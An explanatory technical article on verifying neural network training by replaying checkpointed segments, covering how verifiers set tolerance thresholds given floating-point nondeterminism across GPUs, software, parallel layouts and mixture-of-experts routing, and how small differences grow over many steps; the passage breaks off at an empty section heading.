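# Setting tolerance thresholds when replaying neural network training across different hardware and software

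## What replaying training is, and why it needs a tolerance

Training replay is a method for checking how a developer made a neural network. Training makes many small adjustments to the network's weights, the numbers that its behavior depends on. The party that runs the training (the trainer, or "prover" or "provider" in many papers) saves copies of the weights along the way. A second party, the verifier, loads one of these copies, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the next saved copy. A close match is evidence that the trainer did the reported work. The match is rarely exact across different kinds of hardware or software, so the verifier needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match.

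Clients who pay another company to train a model want to know that they got what they paid for. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a hypothetical education start-up that cannot tell whether its trainer skipped work or planted a hidden behavior. Scientists want to check each other's results without repeating whole training runs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system for this and tests it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Governments may want to check that large training runs keep to agreed rules, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this use.

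Suppose a trainer hands over two saved copies of the weights, 100 training steps apart, with the data and settings for those steps. The verifier reruns the steps on a different model of graphics processor (GPU) and gets final weights that match the trainer's to only a few digits. The trainer's report may be accurate, with the difference caused by the two chips rounding some intermediate sums differently. Or the trainer may have left out part of the data, causing the difference. Srivastava and colleagues got different results when they trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU, even with the same software version, the same random seed and the software's deterministic options switched on. A small difference therefore doesn't prove that the trainer misreported anything, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

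### The parts of a training run

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch, a small group of examples from the training data, and runs the network on it. It computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and then the gradient, which gives for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved. The step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

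W(t) = W(t−1) − η · g(t)

where W(t) stands for the weights after step t, g(t) for the gradient on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

Most developers of large models use an optimizer that stores information from earlier training steps. Adam, a common one, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to compute the weight's next update. These averages are called the optimizer state. Two runs that start from identical weights but different optimizer states will update the weights differently, even on the same batch.

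A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and of the optimizer's state, if it has one. The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment. Segment lengths vary widely. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scientists who check one another's training runs, used 50 steps. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run of the language model GPT-2. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for outsourced training, used up to 2,000 steps, which cut the trainer's storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving every step. Longer segments require more work per replay and give small differences more steps over which to build up.

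### What has to stay fixed

A replay means something only if the verifier repeats the same computation. Both parties have to hold fixed:

- the training data and the order of the batches, since another batch gives another gradient;
- the random seeds, which determine every "random" choice in the program, such as how it crops an image;
- the hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the choice of optimizer;
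- the numerical precision, or how many bits the machine spends on each number;
- the optimizer state at the start of the segment.

In the protocol of Su and colleagues, the client publishes the starting model, data, seeds, schedule and precision before training begins, so that anyone can work out which batch belongs to which step. The trainer saves the optimizer state during training. As a result, the verifier adds no randomness of its own when replaying the training. The client does not specify the hardware, because the tolerance is meant to let the verifier use a different machine.

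It also matters who chooses the seeds, because a trainer who can arrange the data freely can craft or reorder batches to push the weights toward a chosen target. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the dataset and a short number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of one example then produces an unrelated order, so the trainer cannot design the data around an order known in advance.

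### Commit, sample, replay, compare

The basic protocol relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Publishing a checkpoint's hash therefore commits the trainer to that checkpoint without revealing it. To commit to many checkpoints, the trainer usually builds a Merkle tree by hashing each checkpoint, then hashing those hashes together in groups, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every checkpoint. To show later that a particular checkpoint was among them, the trainer reveals it along with the few other hashes needed to recompute the root.

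The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The parties settle the data, seeds and settings, and the tolerance.
2. The trainer trains the model, saves checkpoints at the agreed interval, and publishes the Merkle root.
3. The verifier draws some segments at random, using a number that nobody could have known before the commitment, such as the hash of a later block on a public blockchain.
4. For each drawn segment the trainer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and whatever else the replay needs. The verifier checks them against the root, loads the first checkpoint and runs the steps.
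5. The verifier measures the divergence, the difference between the replayed result and the reported one, and accepts the segment if it is within the tolerance.

The draw has to come after the commitment, because otherwise the trainer could train the drawn segments honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues point out a subtler version of this problem in their own design, where the trainer commits one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time. If the segments are also drawn epoch by epoch, a trainer who has seen the last draw can safely fabricate everything that follows.

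The segments must also form a continuous chain. Su and colleagues use the same committed object for the end of each segment and the start of the next, tie the first checkpoint to the declared starting model, and tie the last to the model that the client receives. Without such a chain, a trainer could commit segments from one run and deliver the model from another, a weakness that Nguyen and colleagues concede in their prototype.

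Hashes don't work for the last step because comparing them shows only whether two sets of weights match exactly. If the sets differ only in the last digit of one weight, their hashes are as different as those of two unrelated models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a way to audit outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), uses a hash match to confirm that the stored data are intact and a numerical match within a tolerance to confirm the computation.

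Verifiers replay only a sample of a run's segments because replaying all of them takes as much computing power as training. Choi and colleagues remark that a government which re-ran every training run in full would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier draws k segments, the chance of missing every fake is at most (1 − s)^k. With a tenth of the run faked, 10 draws miss 35% of the time, and 29 draws bring that below 5%. Sampling therefore limits how much of a run a trainer can fake, but it gives weak protection against one well-placed change. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, 10 draws would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including a particular segment, depending on the length of the run.

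### Where the protocol comes from

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced a replay scheme to let a model's owner prove ownership after a theft, and to let a developer who spreads training over many untrusted computers check the work those computers did. The trainer records the batches, the settings and, at intervals, the weights. The verifier replays selected segments and accepts each one that ends within a distance δ of the recorded weights. This δ is the tolerance, which they call a slack parameter. They wrote that the verifier should calibrate it before verification starts, because it depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the segment length, but that the law might prescribe it instead.

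They also showed why the verifier should replay segments rather than the whole run. They measured replay error as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. For a small image classifier, replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1%. Replaying all 200 epochs from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of about 95%, which means the verifier's model ended up nearly as far from the trainer's as an independently trained model would be.

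Later work changed how the verifier chooses which segments to replay. Jia and colleagues had the verifier replay the largest weight changes in each epoch instead of a random selection. This was meant to catch a thief who trains a fresh model briefly, jumps to the stolen weights, and presents the two pieces as one run. Such a record contains a single false segment among thousands, which random draws would probably miss, but the jump is far larger than any genuine update. The weakness, which Jia and colleagues recognized, is that a trainer who knows the rule can make enough large, genuine updates in each epoch to use up the verifier's budget. Su and colleagues select segments at random, as do Nguyen and colleagues. Choi and colleagues replay both segments that look suspicious and a random selection.

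### Two kinds of error

A verifier with a tolerance can make two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when an honest segment exceeds the tolerance. A false acceptance occurs when a segment with an undeclared change stays within the tolerance. An undeclared change is any departure from the reported training, such as using different data, skipping work or lowering the precision.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two errors depend on each other. It sorts 100 honest segments and 100 segments with some undeclared change by their divergence, expressed as a fraction of how far the weights moved over the segment.

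| Divergence | Honest segments | Segments with an undeclared change |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.001 | ██████████ 50 | 0 |
| 0.001 to 0.003 | ███████ 34 | █ 3 |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | ███ 13 | ███ 14 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | █ 3 | ███████ 33 |
| above 0.03 | 0 | ██████████ 50 |

With a tolerance of 0.003, the verifier rejects 16 honest segments and accepts 3 changed ones. At 0.01, it rejects 3 honest segments and accepts 17 changed ones. At 0.03, it rejects no honest segments but accepts half of the changed ones. As long as the differences measured for the two groups overlap, adjusting the tolerance reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the verifier has to separate the groups with a better measure of difference or a less noisy replay. If the replay reproduces every bit, the difference is zero for all honest segments, so the tolerance can be zero too.

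The sketch makes the verifier's task look easier than it is in one respect. A verifier can measure the honest column by replaying segments known to be honest, but the other column depends on what the trainer chooses to do, and a trainer who knows the tolerance will look for a change that stays within it.

Both errors occurred in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, with the same small image network. Each verifier set a tolerance by replaying a training run of their own, and because the GPU's arithmetic for this type of network is not exactly repeatable, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. On this scale, 1 means that the reported end point is off by as much as the weights moved during the whole segment. One dishonest trainer stopped after 35 of a segment's 50 steps and passed off the old weights as the result. The segment passed because its divergence was 0.58 and that verifier's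 tolerance was 0.65. Elsewhere in the same experiment, replay led verifiers to reject about 3% of the honest runs. These networks had at most 500,000 weights, so the results are little evidence about large models, but they show how widely a tolerance can vary when each verifier sets it from a single run.

Errors on individual segments also add up over a whole audit. Su and colleagues found that at most 0.433% of honest steps exceeded their limit, before they added a safety margin. If one failure is enough to reject a run, and failures are independent, an audit of 29 segments at that rate rejects about 12% of honest trainers. False acceptances weaken the sampling argument too. With 29 draws, the chance of missing a run that is one-tenth fake is under 5% if every fake segment fails on replay, as assumed earlier, but about 23% if half of them pass.

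The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the trainer loses the fee and some or all of a deposit. They calculate that such penalties can make honesty more profitable than cheating only if the chance of catching a cheat exceeds the chance of rejecting an honest trainer. Choi and colleagues treat a failed segment as a reason to investigate further. The verifier can replay the segment several more times, and if the replays produce similar weights but the trainer's reported weights are far from them, ordinary noise is an unlikely explanation.

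## Why the same training step gives different results on different machines

Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Most additions and multiplications produce more digits than the format can hold, so the hardware rounds the result. Each rounding error is tiny, but one training step of a large model takes trillions of operations, and different machines carry them out in different orders, which changes the rounding. Two machines can therefore run the same training step correctly and end with different weights.

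### Rounding and the order of additions

Number formats differ in how many binary digits they keep. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists 24 for the 32-bit format fp32, 11 for fp16, and only 8 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models. This means bfloat16 can hold every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1, rounding to bfloat16 after each addition. If it adds them from left to right, 257 rounds to 256 under the usual rounding rule, both times, and the total is 256. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 258.

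- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Adding the other 1 gives 257 again, which rounds to 256 again.
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. The sum 1 + 1 is exactly 2, and bfloat16 can hold 258.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the placement of the brackets can change the result. Both answers above follow the rounding rule at every step, so neither is a malfunction.

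Training programs usually keep long sums in fp32 and round to 16 bits only at the end. This makes disagreements rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.1628 (shortened here) and 0.2 in fp32 in two different orders. The two sums differ only in their last bits, but they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so in fp16 they become 23.375 and 23.390625, a gap of about one part in 1,500. Rounding can also erase a difference. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) changed a single fp32 weight by the smallest possible amount, and the conversion to fp16 often removed the change, leaving the two training runs identical.

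### One matrix multiplication on a GPU

Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a training step. Each number in the output matrix is a sum of products,

d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_K b_K

where K is often in the thousands. Several design choices, some in software and some in the chip, determine the order in which a GPU adds these products.

The GPU runs a small program called a kernel. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) describes how the kernel cuts the matrices into rectangular tiles, assigns them to different parts of the chip, and combines the results. The tile size determines which products the chip adds together first. GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so the fastest tile size on one model is often not the fastest on another.

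If the output matrix is small and K is large, there are too few tiles to use the whole chip. The kernel may then split each sum among groups of threads, which is called split-K. With K = 4,096 and a four-way split, four groups of threads each add 1,024 products, and the kernel combines the four partial sums. An eight-way split groups the additions differently and can give a different answer.

The result also depends on how the kernel combines the partial sums. In the classic version of split-K, each group adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an atomic addition, which prevents two groups from overwriting each other. The order of the additions then depends on which group finishes first, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. This order can change between two runs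 on the same chip.

At the lowest level, the GPU's matrix units (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores) add several products at once. NVIDIA publishes little about how they do this, so Khattak and Mikaitis worked it out by feeding chosen inputs to eleven NVIDIA GPU models. They then built software imitations and tested them against the real chips on up to ten million random inputs. A matrix unit lines up the products with the largest one, cuts off the digits that extend past its internal width, adds what remains, and shortens the total to the output format. The table shows how these steps vary across GPUs for 16-bit inputs and fp32 outputs.

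| GPU | Products added at once | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

A V100 and an A100 give different results for the sum 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴. The V100 drops both small terms because they lie beyond the 23rd binary digit after the point, so it returns 1. The A100 keeps one more digit and returns the exact answer, 1 + 2⁻²³. Differences between machines also depend on the number format. The H100 and B200 behave alike for 16-bit inputs, but for 8-bit inputs the B200 keeps 25 digits, while the H100's native 8-bit instruction keeps 13.

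These units do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for rounding ordinary floating-point operations, and other manufacturers make different choices. Even the reverse-engineered descriptions of NVIDIA's units don't fully agree. Contrary to earlier reports, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* that the units do not round toward zero when they accumulate, while both *Hawkeye* (2026) and Khattak and Mikaitis describe units that cut digits off.

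A verifier needs more than a GPU with matching matrix units. The A100 and L40S have the same entries in the table, but when Cooper and colleagues ran seven fp32 multiplications on both with identical software, all seven results differed. They attribute such differences to the software, which runs different kernels on different chips.

### Causes in the software

NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels for the same operation and selects one according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. No specification governs the selection, so a new library version can change the order of additions even if the training code stays the same. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking neural network computations, therefore has the provider record the device type, kernel versions and number formats along with each result. Changing the batch size can also change the kernel.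 *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that the resulting differences are systematic, not random, so a verifier can't rely on averaging several replays with the same setup to cancel them out.

Some software picks kernels by autotuning, which means timing several candidates on the local machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one device changed the result for 1 of the 9, because some candidates were almost equally fast and the timings varied slightly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the frameworks' documentation lists both autotuning and atomic additions as known sources of nondeterminism.

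Compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions, introduce further differences. Many chips can compute a × b + c either as one fused instruction that rounds once or as a multiplication and an addition that each round. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that anyone could reproduce its steps exactly. They note in *OPEN-1B* that compilers choose between these two methods differently for different hardware. They also had to deal with numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple's GPUs replace with zero and NVIDIA's GPUs keep by default.

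Software can also fuse several operations into one kernel to save time. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system, gives a case where training prevents this. The training program has to save a normalization layer's output to compute gradients later, while a program that only generates text can fuse the layer with its neighbors. Fusing changes the order of calculation, and in bfloat16 the results visibly differ. A verifier would have the same problem if its software fused different operations from the trainer's.

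Two parties can also use different precision even when both report training in fp32. Recent NVIDIA GPUs often run "fp32" matrix multiplications in TF32, which first rounds the inputs to about the precision of fp16. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a switch that turns this off, but the switch does not affect kernels written with Triton, a separate programming tool.

The number of devices affects the order of addition because large training runs divide each batch among many GPUs. Suppose a batch has eight examples with gradients g₁ to g₈. Two devices compute (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) + (g₅ + g₆ + g₇ + g₈), while four devices first add the gradients in pairs. Tensor parallelism, which spreads a single matrix multiplication over several GPUs, can also split the sum of products within that multiplication, much as split-K does inside one chip. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel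 Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists tensor parallelism among the main reasons results vary. A verifier will usually have fewer GPUs than the trainer, so the layout will probably differ even when both use the same chip.

Some mismatches come from differences in random numbers or input data rather than from rounding. Donaghy and colleagues found that the same seed yields different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, and that ordinary data loaders change the order of the batches when the number of devices changes. While testing text generation, Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight had different inputs. In the worst case, this alone made the outputs diverge for more than a third of the prompts. A tolerance wide enough to cover such mismatches would be far too loose,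 so the verifier has to remove them before measuring numerical noise.

### How large the differences are

The right tolerance depends on whether the verifier uses the trainer's own machine, the same chip model with different software or a different layout, or a different chip model. The table below gives recent measurements. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared one training step spread over several GPUs with the same step on a single GPU to find bugs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same weights through a text-generation program and a training program. Two of the studies report KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and grows as their predictions differ more.

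| What changed | Model and precision | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | very small language model, fp32 on CPUs and fp16 on a GPU | none after three steps | Xin |
| Layout of parallelism | 25 million weights, fp32 on CPUs | KL of 4 × 10⁻⁹ after eight steps | Xin |
| Number of CPU threads | same model, fp32 | KL of 7 × 10⁻⁹ after eight steps | Xin |
| Layout of parallelism, on L40S GPUs | GPT-type model, bfloat16 | activations and gradients differ by roughly one bfloat16 rounding error after one step | Jiang and colleagues |
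| Software, without any training | Qwen3-8B | KL of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Ma and colleagues |
| Chip model (A100, L40S, H100) | single matrix multiplications, fp32 | largest differences of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale | Cooper and colleagues |

Running the same training step twice on the same machine can give identical results. Matrix kernels on a single device typically return the same bits every time, and Xin's repeated runs matched exactly even with four processes exchanging gradients. Yao and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ, and the likely causes are atomic additions or autotuning. Nguyen and colleagues' image networks had this problem. A verifier who sees a difference on the trainer's own machine should therefore try to switch off the operation responsible before widening the tolerance.

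When the same chip model runs different software or uses a different layout, the size of the resulting differences depends largely on numerical precision. Jiang and colleagues measured each difference as a relative error, ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A and B are the two versions of a set of numbers and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A single bfloat16 rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%, and the differences they measured between honest runs were of that order.

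Rounding errors build up within a single training step. Let ε be the relative size of one rounding error and L the number of layers. The expected error in the network's final activations, the values each layer passes on, grows at most roughly in proportion to L · ε. Gradients travel backward from the last layer to the first, and their error can be multiplied by a factor C, close to 1, at every layer. The limit on the gradient error at layer l is therefore proportional to C^(L+1−l) · ε. A tolerance of exactly one ε would reject correct computations in deep networks, although in tests with 128 layers the errors stayed within a small multiple of ε.

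The bugs that Jiang and colleagues examined produced errors of about 100 ε, where ε is the number format's rounding error. In bfloat16, that is a gradient error of 40% or more. A trainer who replaces a few examples in a large batch may change the gradient far less than that, so the change may be harder to distinguish from ordinary rounding noise than those bugs were.

A step of plain stochastic gradient descent moves the weights by η · g, so a gradient error Δg changes the result by η · Δg. Apart from rounding of the weights themselves, the divergence after one step, as a fraction of how far the weights moved, is therefore ‖Δg‖ / ‖g‖, the relative error of the gradient. Adam does not preserve this proportion. Its first step moves nearly every weight by about the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of that weight's gradient. If a gradient is so close to zero that rounding flips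 its sign, the two machines move that weight a full step in opposite directions.

Cooper and colleagues tested seven multiplications on three GPU models, and none gave the same bits on all three. The A100 and H100 results matched for three of the multiplications, while the A100 and L40S results matched for none, so a tolerance measured on one pair of chips may be too tight for another. When two chips' results didn't match, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but even the largest differences were several hundred times smaller than a bfloat16 rounding error. In fp32, changing the chip can therefore matter much less than changing the precision.

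Yao and colleagues compared individual fp32 operations across four NVIDIA GPUs, in models including Qwen3-8B and an image generator. For language models and similar networks, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case that IEEE 754 allows. Worst-case formulas assume that rounding errors all add up in the same direction, which rarely happens, so tolerances based on them are much looser than necessary.

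Su and colleagues replayed training steps on nine NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU. Gradient differences between honest runs were usually largest early in training, when the loss was high, and shrank later. A tolerance measured only on late steps could therefore reject honest early steps.

Benchmark scores don't reliably show the size of numerical noise. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a bfloat16 model with 7 billion weights whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation, even though the weights stayed the same. A model that generates text picks one token at a time, so when two candidates are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one it picks and all the text that follows.

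### When rounding sends a token to another expert

Mixture-of-experts models can also amplify rounding errors inside the network. Each layer has many small blocks of weights, called experts, in place of one large block. A router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. When the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring one left out have almost equal scores, a rounding error can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, and a different expert receives its gradient. In a dense model, which has no router, a small error in the input normally causes only a small error in the output.

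Xin measured this by training small mixture-of-experts models with the same data and seed under nine layouts. After 16 steps in fp32, switching layouts changed 0.06% to 0.08% of the routing choices in the layouts examined, and using a different number of CPU threads changed 0.10%. Almost all the changed choices were near-ties, with a typical score gap several hundred times smaller than that of the unchanged ones. A dense model of the same active size showed no measurable difference in its predictions at that point. In fp16 on a GPU, 0.2% to 0.4% of choices changed.

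Near-ties become more common as the number of experts grows. Early in training, they made up 2.7% of routing choices with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64. The models had at most 117 million weights, so these percentages may not hold for large models, but Ma and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. When they compared the two programs on this model, about 10% of the routing choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence was 1.5 × 10⁻³, more than twice that of the dense Qwen3-8B.

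Some mixture-of-experts software limits how many tokens each expert may take, or balances the load between experts, separately on each machine instead of over the whole batch. A new layout then changes the calculation itself, not only the rounding. In Xin's runs, switching on such per-machine rules changed the predictions about 400 times more after eight steps than a change of layout alone. The verifier needs to know whether the trainer applied these rules per machine or over the whole batch.

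Router errors make it hard to set a tolerance because they come in jumps. Two honest replays of a step may agree closely except in the few experts that received different tokens, and the size of the disagreement depends on how many near-ties the batch contained. Ma and colleagues showed that much of this disagreement is avoidable. When they recorded the routing choices in one program and imposed them on the other, the KL divergence fell to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the dense model's level. A trainer could record routing choices for the verifier in the same way. The verifier would then have to check that each recorded choice that differs from its own was a near-tie. Otherwise, a trainer could use the record to hide an undeclared change.

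## How small differences grow over many training steps

Replaying one training step usually produces weights very close to the trainer's. The next step starts from these slightly different weights, so it produces a slightly different gradient, and it also adds new rounding errors. After many steps, the gap may still be tiny, or the two models may be very different. The size of the gap depends on the shape of the loss around the weights, the optimizer, and the number of steps the verifier replays.

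### A formula for the gap

Let W(t) be the trainer's weights after step t, V(t) the verifier's, and e(t) = V(t) − W(t) the gap between them. With g(W) for the gradient at weights W, plain gradient descent gives:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) − η · g(V(t)) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the new difference that rounding adds in that step. While the gap is small, the two gradients differ by about H(t) · e(t), where H(t) is the Hessian of the loss. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

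e(t+1) ≈ (I − η · H(t)) · e(t) + r(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes the local curvature, which is how the gradient changes when the weights move a little. The curvature h is positive in directions where the loss curves upward, near zero where the loss is almost flat, and negative where it curves downward. In each of these directions the Hessian acts like the single number h, so every step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh and adds a new rounding error.

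### Contraction, random walk and expansion

**Contraction.** If h lies between 0 and 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1. Both runs move toward the same minimum, and old errors shrink with each step. New errors keep the gap between the runs from vanishing, but it stays bounded.

If h is close to zero, the factor is close to 1, and errors simply add up. Independent random errors partly cancel, as in a random walk, so the gap grows with the square root of the number of steps. If rounding errors push in the same direction at every step, as they do with some differences between GPU kernels, the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps.

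The gap between two runs grows exponentially if the curvature h is negative or above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because each step multiplies the gap by a factor larger than 1 in size. When h is negative, runs on opposite sides of a ridge move away from each other. When h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher on the other side. At a factor of 1.01 per step, an initial gap becomes about 2.7 times larger after 100 steps and about 21,000 times larger after 1,000.

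The table shows the typical gap when rounding adds an independent random error of size r at every step.

| Regime | Factor per step | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | 0.9 | 2.3 r | 2.3 r |
| Random walk | 1 | 10 r | 32 r |
| Expansion | 1.01 | 18 r | 148,000 r |

A real network has millions or billions of directions, and their curvature changes during training, so all three regimes occur at once. The expanding directions may have little effect over a short segment, but they dominate after enough steps.

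In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) derive that an initial gap between two training runs can grow at most exponentially, at a rate that depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. The derivation holds only while the gap is small. Later the gap levels off, because two runs rarely end up much further apart than two unrelated models.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proved that the entropy of the training process grows linearly with the number of steps, assuming independent hardware noise at every step. Entropy is a logarithmic measure of how many different paths training could take, so the number of paths grows exponentially. The theorem does not give the distance between two runs, so it does not justify a tolerance that rises in proportion to segment length.

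### Momentum, Adam and the learning rate

Many optimizers use momentum, so each step follows a decaying sum of past gradients. With the common decay factor of 0.9, a single gradient error eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum. The true gradients also have ten times the effect, so in flat directions the gap is the same fraction of segment displacement (the distance the weights move over the segment) with or without momentum. But along a ridge, momentum speeds up the gap's exponential growth. A gap that would grow by 0.1% per step without momentum grows by about 0.9% per step with it.

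Adam divides each weight's update by s, the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. With learning rate η, an error δ in the gradient shifts the weight by about ηδ/s, compared with ηδ under plain gradient descent. Suppose rounding causes an error of 10⁻⁹ in the gradients of two weights, one with typical gradients of 10⁻² and the other with typical gradients of 10⁻⁷. Under plain gradient descent, the error shifts both weights by the same tiny amount. Under Adam, it is a ten-millionth of a normal step for the first weight and 1% of a normal step for the second. This can happen because a tiny gradient is often the sum of much larger terms that nearly cancel, and the rounding error depends on the size of those terms. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, commonly 10⁻⁸, which limits the effect for the smallest gradients.

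The division also affects later growth. For a single weight, the factor per step becomes roughly 1 − ηh/s, so a weight with tiny gradients has a much higher effective learning rate and can enter the expanding regime sooner. The running averages also differ between the two runs. With common settings, Adam's average of squared gradients has a memory of about 1,000 steps, so an error in it can outlast a whole segment. Kwok and colleagues found that small image networks were more sensitive to perturbations with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, although they tried only one learning rate for each.

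The learning rate sets the speed of both contraction and expansion. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it later. In the same image networks, making the warm-up ten times longer or the batch four times larger made training less sensitive. Jia and colleagues replayed 12-step segments at several learning rates. The error hardly changed at rates well below 1 and jumped at a rate of 1. The formula predicts such a jump when a higher rate pushes more directions past 2/η.

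Late in training, a low learning rate slows the growth of the gap, but it also shrinks the segment displacement. The rounding error from storing the updated weights does not shrink with it, so numerical noise can become a larger fraction of the displacement even though the replay is more stable.

### Measured growth

The clearest exponential growth comes from a deliberately simple experiment in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025). The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to recognize handwritten digits. Every step used the whole training set, which removed gradient noise. They made a copy of the network with each weight shifted by at most 10⁻⁸, then trained both versions at a learning rate of 10. The distance between the two grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then leveled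 off. Averaged over 50 starting points, it roughly doubled at every step during the growth phase.

At low learning rates, small differences did not grow exponentially. Exponential growth appeared as the rate rose from 1 to 10, and *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the same transition. These rates are far higher than usual, so the experiment shows that exponential growth is possible, but it doesn't show that normal training doubles errors at every step. Training can also move toward exponential growth by itself. When the learning rate η was near 7.5, the largest curvature in these networks climbed during training toward 2/η, the boundary between differences shrinking and growing.

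The best measurements for large language models come from a paper about jailbreaks, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), in which Chang, Kuo and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights three times. The runs used the same starting weights, seed, code and GPU model, but not deterministic settings. After one step, two runs differed by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the size of the weights. After 100 steps, they differed by 1.9 × 10⁻², about 7,600 times as much. If each step had only added another error the size of the first, the gap would have grown about 10-fold if the errors were random, and at most 100-fold if they all went in the same direction.

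That growth averages about 9% per step. Some of it may reflect warm-up instead of amplification, since a rising learning rate makes each new error larger than the last. Using a second machine with the same GPU model had almost no effect on the gap at step 100, which was 2.0 × 10⁻². The weights differed from step 1, but the loss, logged to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so matching loss logs are poor evidence that the weights match.

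Chang and colleagues also repeated a full run of 69,369 steps that another group had trained on different hardware and software. The distance between the original and the rerun was 86% of the distance between two runs with different seeds by step 2,500, and 94.4% at the end. A second rerun, on the same hardware and software as the first, ended almost as far from the first rerun, at 93.5% of the distance between seeds. After enough amplification, the final distance hardly depends on whether the original difference came from a new chip or from variation on the same one. Both reruns trained successfully, with a loss on held-out text close to that of the original runs.

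Deterministic software settings on one machine can remove the new errors, but they don't always remove all of them. When Jia and colleagues turned on PyTorch's deterministic operations, the error in their full-run replay of ResNet-20, a small image network, fell from 95% to 57%. For the larger ResNet-50, the error stayed at about 82%.

### Early training, late training and fine-tuning

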